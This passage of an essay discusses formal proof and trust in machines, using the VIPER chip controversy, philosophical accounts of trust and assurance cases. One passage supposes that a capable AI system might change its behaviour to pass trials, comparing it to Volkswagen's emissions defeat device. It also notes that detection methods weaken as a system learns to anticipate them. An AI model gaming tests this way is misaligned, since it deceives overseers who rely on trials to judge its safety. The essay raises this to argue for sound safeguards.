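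People still have to ask whether a theorem means what its promoters claim, because no checker can do that for them. Cohn's proof program accepted the million steps, but Cohn had to point out that they did not cover arithmetic. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument is therefore still strong when applied to specifications. Keles's complaint that nobody can examine all the specifications of AI-verified software is a modern version of it.

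### Can anyone prove something about a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. A proof concerns a mathematical object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine that can overheat or break. Fetzer called it a category mistake to speak of proving a running program correct. Dickson made essentially the same point in 2024, arguing that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects.

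MacKenzie reports that specialists mostly agree that a proof can only relate two models, one of the intended behaviour and one of the design. Kershaw, in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's review, conceded that strictly speaking nobody can claim a proof of a physical device. Cohn added that an intention can't be the subject of a proof either, since it exists only in the designers' minds. So a proof leaves a gap between the designers' intention and the specification, and another between the design and the actual chip.

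A similar gap appeared in the work on VIPER's proofs. RSRE had described the block level partly in drawings, which Cohn had to translate into logic. In the first attempt, Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines. The results looked plausible, and Cohn found the mistake only by chance, well into the proof.

Fetzer's objection shows that no proof can guarantee a machine's behaviour by itself, but a proof can still be useful. Engineers calculate the strength of an idealised bridge, and the calculation helps because they have good evidence that real steel behaves much like the steel in their equations. Brian Hayes, reviewing MacKenzie's book for American Scientist (2002), added that more ordinary obstacles usually stop a software proof first. For example, the instruction x = y + 1 seems to change only x, but if x and y are names for the same place in memory, it changes y too. A proof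 has to account for every such possibility.

The gap between model and machine matters most when people outside the field hear that a chip has been "proved". Specialists mean that its design matches its specification, but a pilot may think it cannot fail. MacKenzie found that fatal accidents involving computers result more often from how people and computers interact than from computer failures, and that undue trust in computers plays a significant part. Overstating what a proof shows could therefore make a system more dangerous, even if the proof is valid.

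### Relying on a thing and trusting someone

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by it. They relied on his habits, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in one day. People who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill and accept that the person could harm them. If that person lets them down, they may feel betrayed as well as disappointed.

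By this distinction, people could rely on VIPER but not trust it, because a chip has no goodwill. Charter had trusted the ministry, and complained that the ministry had misled it about what the scientists had done. It did not claim that the chip had failed, since nobody had found a fault, and a better chip would not have settled the complaint.

People disagree about whether an AI system could have goodwill, but a guarantee can make the question less important. The water heater's guard works even if the controller was written to boil the tank, so the owner can rely on the heater without trusting the controller, but still has to trust the people who wrote the specification, built the guard and described what it does.

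Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give an account that fits machines better. A user who trusts an AI system accepts risk, believing that the system will keep a particular contract, which may be explicit or implied. For example, the contract might be that a diagnostic program is as accurate for women as for men. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. Trust is warranted only if it results from this ability, so trust should fall if the system becomes less able to keep the contract.

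Suppose RSRE had made two versions of VIPER, one with a faulty adder. An advertisement calling the chip "proven correct" would have been equally persuasive for both, so trust based on it would be unwarranted even for the good version. A complete proof, verified by a sound checker, would have distinguished them if the models were accurate and the specification covered addition. Proof can therefore be an excellent basis for warranted trust, but only in the contract it covers. VIPER's buyers thought the contract was that the chip would work, but the finished proof showed only that two descriptions agreed about the order of operations.

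### Is proof necessary for trust?

People rightly rely on many things without a proof. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still do not fully understand how they work. Trials and long experience show how often the drugs cause harm. Passengers rely on airliners because of careful design, testing and millions of earlier flights. VIPER may have been among the most reliable microprocessors of its time, despite its unfinished proof.

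Testing also seems to find more software errors than the statistics alone would suggest. One possible explanation, which MacKenzie mentions, is that programmers test where they know mistakes are likely. Another is that the programs people study are the ones good enough to come into wide use.

Defenders of proof reply that a capable AI system, unlike an anaesthetic, might change its behaviour to pass a trial. Its trials would then not be a fair sample of how it will behave.

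This is a good reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone, but it does not show that proof is the only alternative. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Independent researchers noticed the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. Investigators can vary their tests, inspect a system's internals or look for evidence that the system cannot control. These methods become less reliable as the system gets better at anticipating them, and investigators may discover the deception only after the damage is done.

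The case for requiring proof is therefore strongest for systems that might outwit their testers and could do irreversible harm. Even there, people need a safeguard that does not depend on the system's cooperation, and a proved guard is only one option. Another is to keep a dangerous machine physically disconnected, although someone must then make sure that nobody connects it. Ordinary testing is usually enough for a program that sorts photographs.

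### Is proof sufficient?

A proof does not show that its assumptions are true or that its specification captures the intended behaviour, so people who rely on a proved system need other evidence for both.

The doubt that remains after a proof can be far larger than the risk the proof removes. Suppose a guarantee depends on five independent assumptions, and engineers are 99% confident in each. They can be only about 95% confident that all five hold, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. A perfect proof doesn't change this figure. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, most of the remaining work is in justifying the assumptions.

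Adding assumptions to the proof would not cover every kind of accident either. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between components that all meet their requirements. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a wrong sensor reading caused a control program to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover. A proof that the program followed its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the specification itself was flawed.

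Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat proof as one kind of evidence within an assurance case, which resembles the safety case that makers of driverless vehicles must present. Each claim in the case needs evidence suited to it. They recommend combining three strategies: avoiding faults, tolerating those that occur, and limiting the damage when a system fails anyway, as when a train stops because its signalling has broken down. Proof belongs mainly to the first strategy, but it can also support the others, for example by showing that a guard will always stop the train when its signalling fails.

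They favour guards because they consider the first strategy infeasible as the main one for learned systems. They also prefer the word "dependable" to "trustworthy", which they find slightly anthropomorphic. Their preference fits Baier's distinction, since "dependable" describes something we can rely on without attributing goodwill to it.

VIPER's designers had many of the pieces of such an argument. An assurance case for the chip might have looked like this:

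| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The specification describes what users need | Review by the engineers who will use the chip, and trial programs |
| The design meets the specification | A complete proof, checked by two separate programs |
| The manufactured chip matches the design | Tests of actual chips |
| A breakdown will not cause an accident | Two processors that compare results and stop if they differ |
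| Users know what the proof leaves out | A plain list of assumptions and missing features, with training |

The second and fourth claims support each other. Comparing two identical processors protects against a broken part, because both are unlikely to break in the same way at once. It does not protect against a design fault, because both processors would share the fault and the comparison would not reveal it. A proof can rule out such a fault but cannot stop a part from wearing out. Kershaw wrote that the team had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into making the design correct.

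Engineers still combine proof with other methods even when their proofs are much stronger. According to the University of Oxford, a project that began as an undergraduate's work formally verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor designed for security. Electronic Specifier's *Formal verification further enhances CHERIoT-Ibex* reports that the proofs hold for all possible executions, but that the project's engineers also use conventional testing and advise against relying on any single technique.
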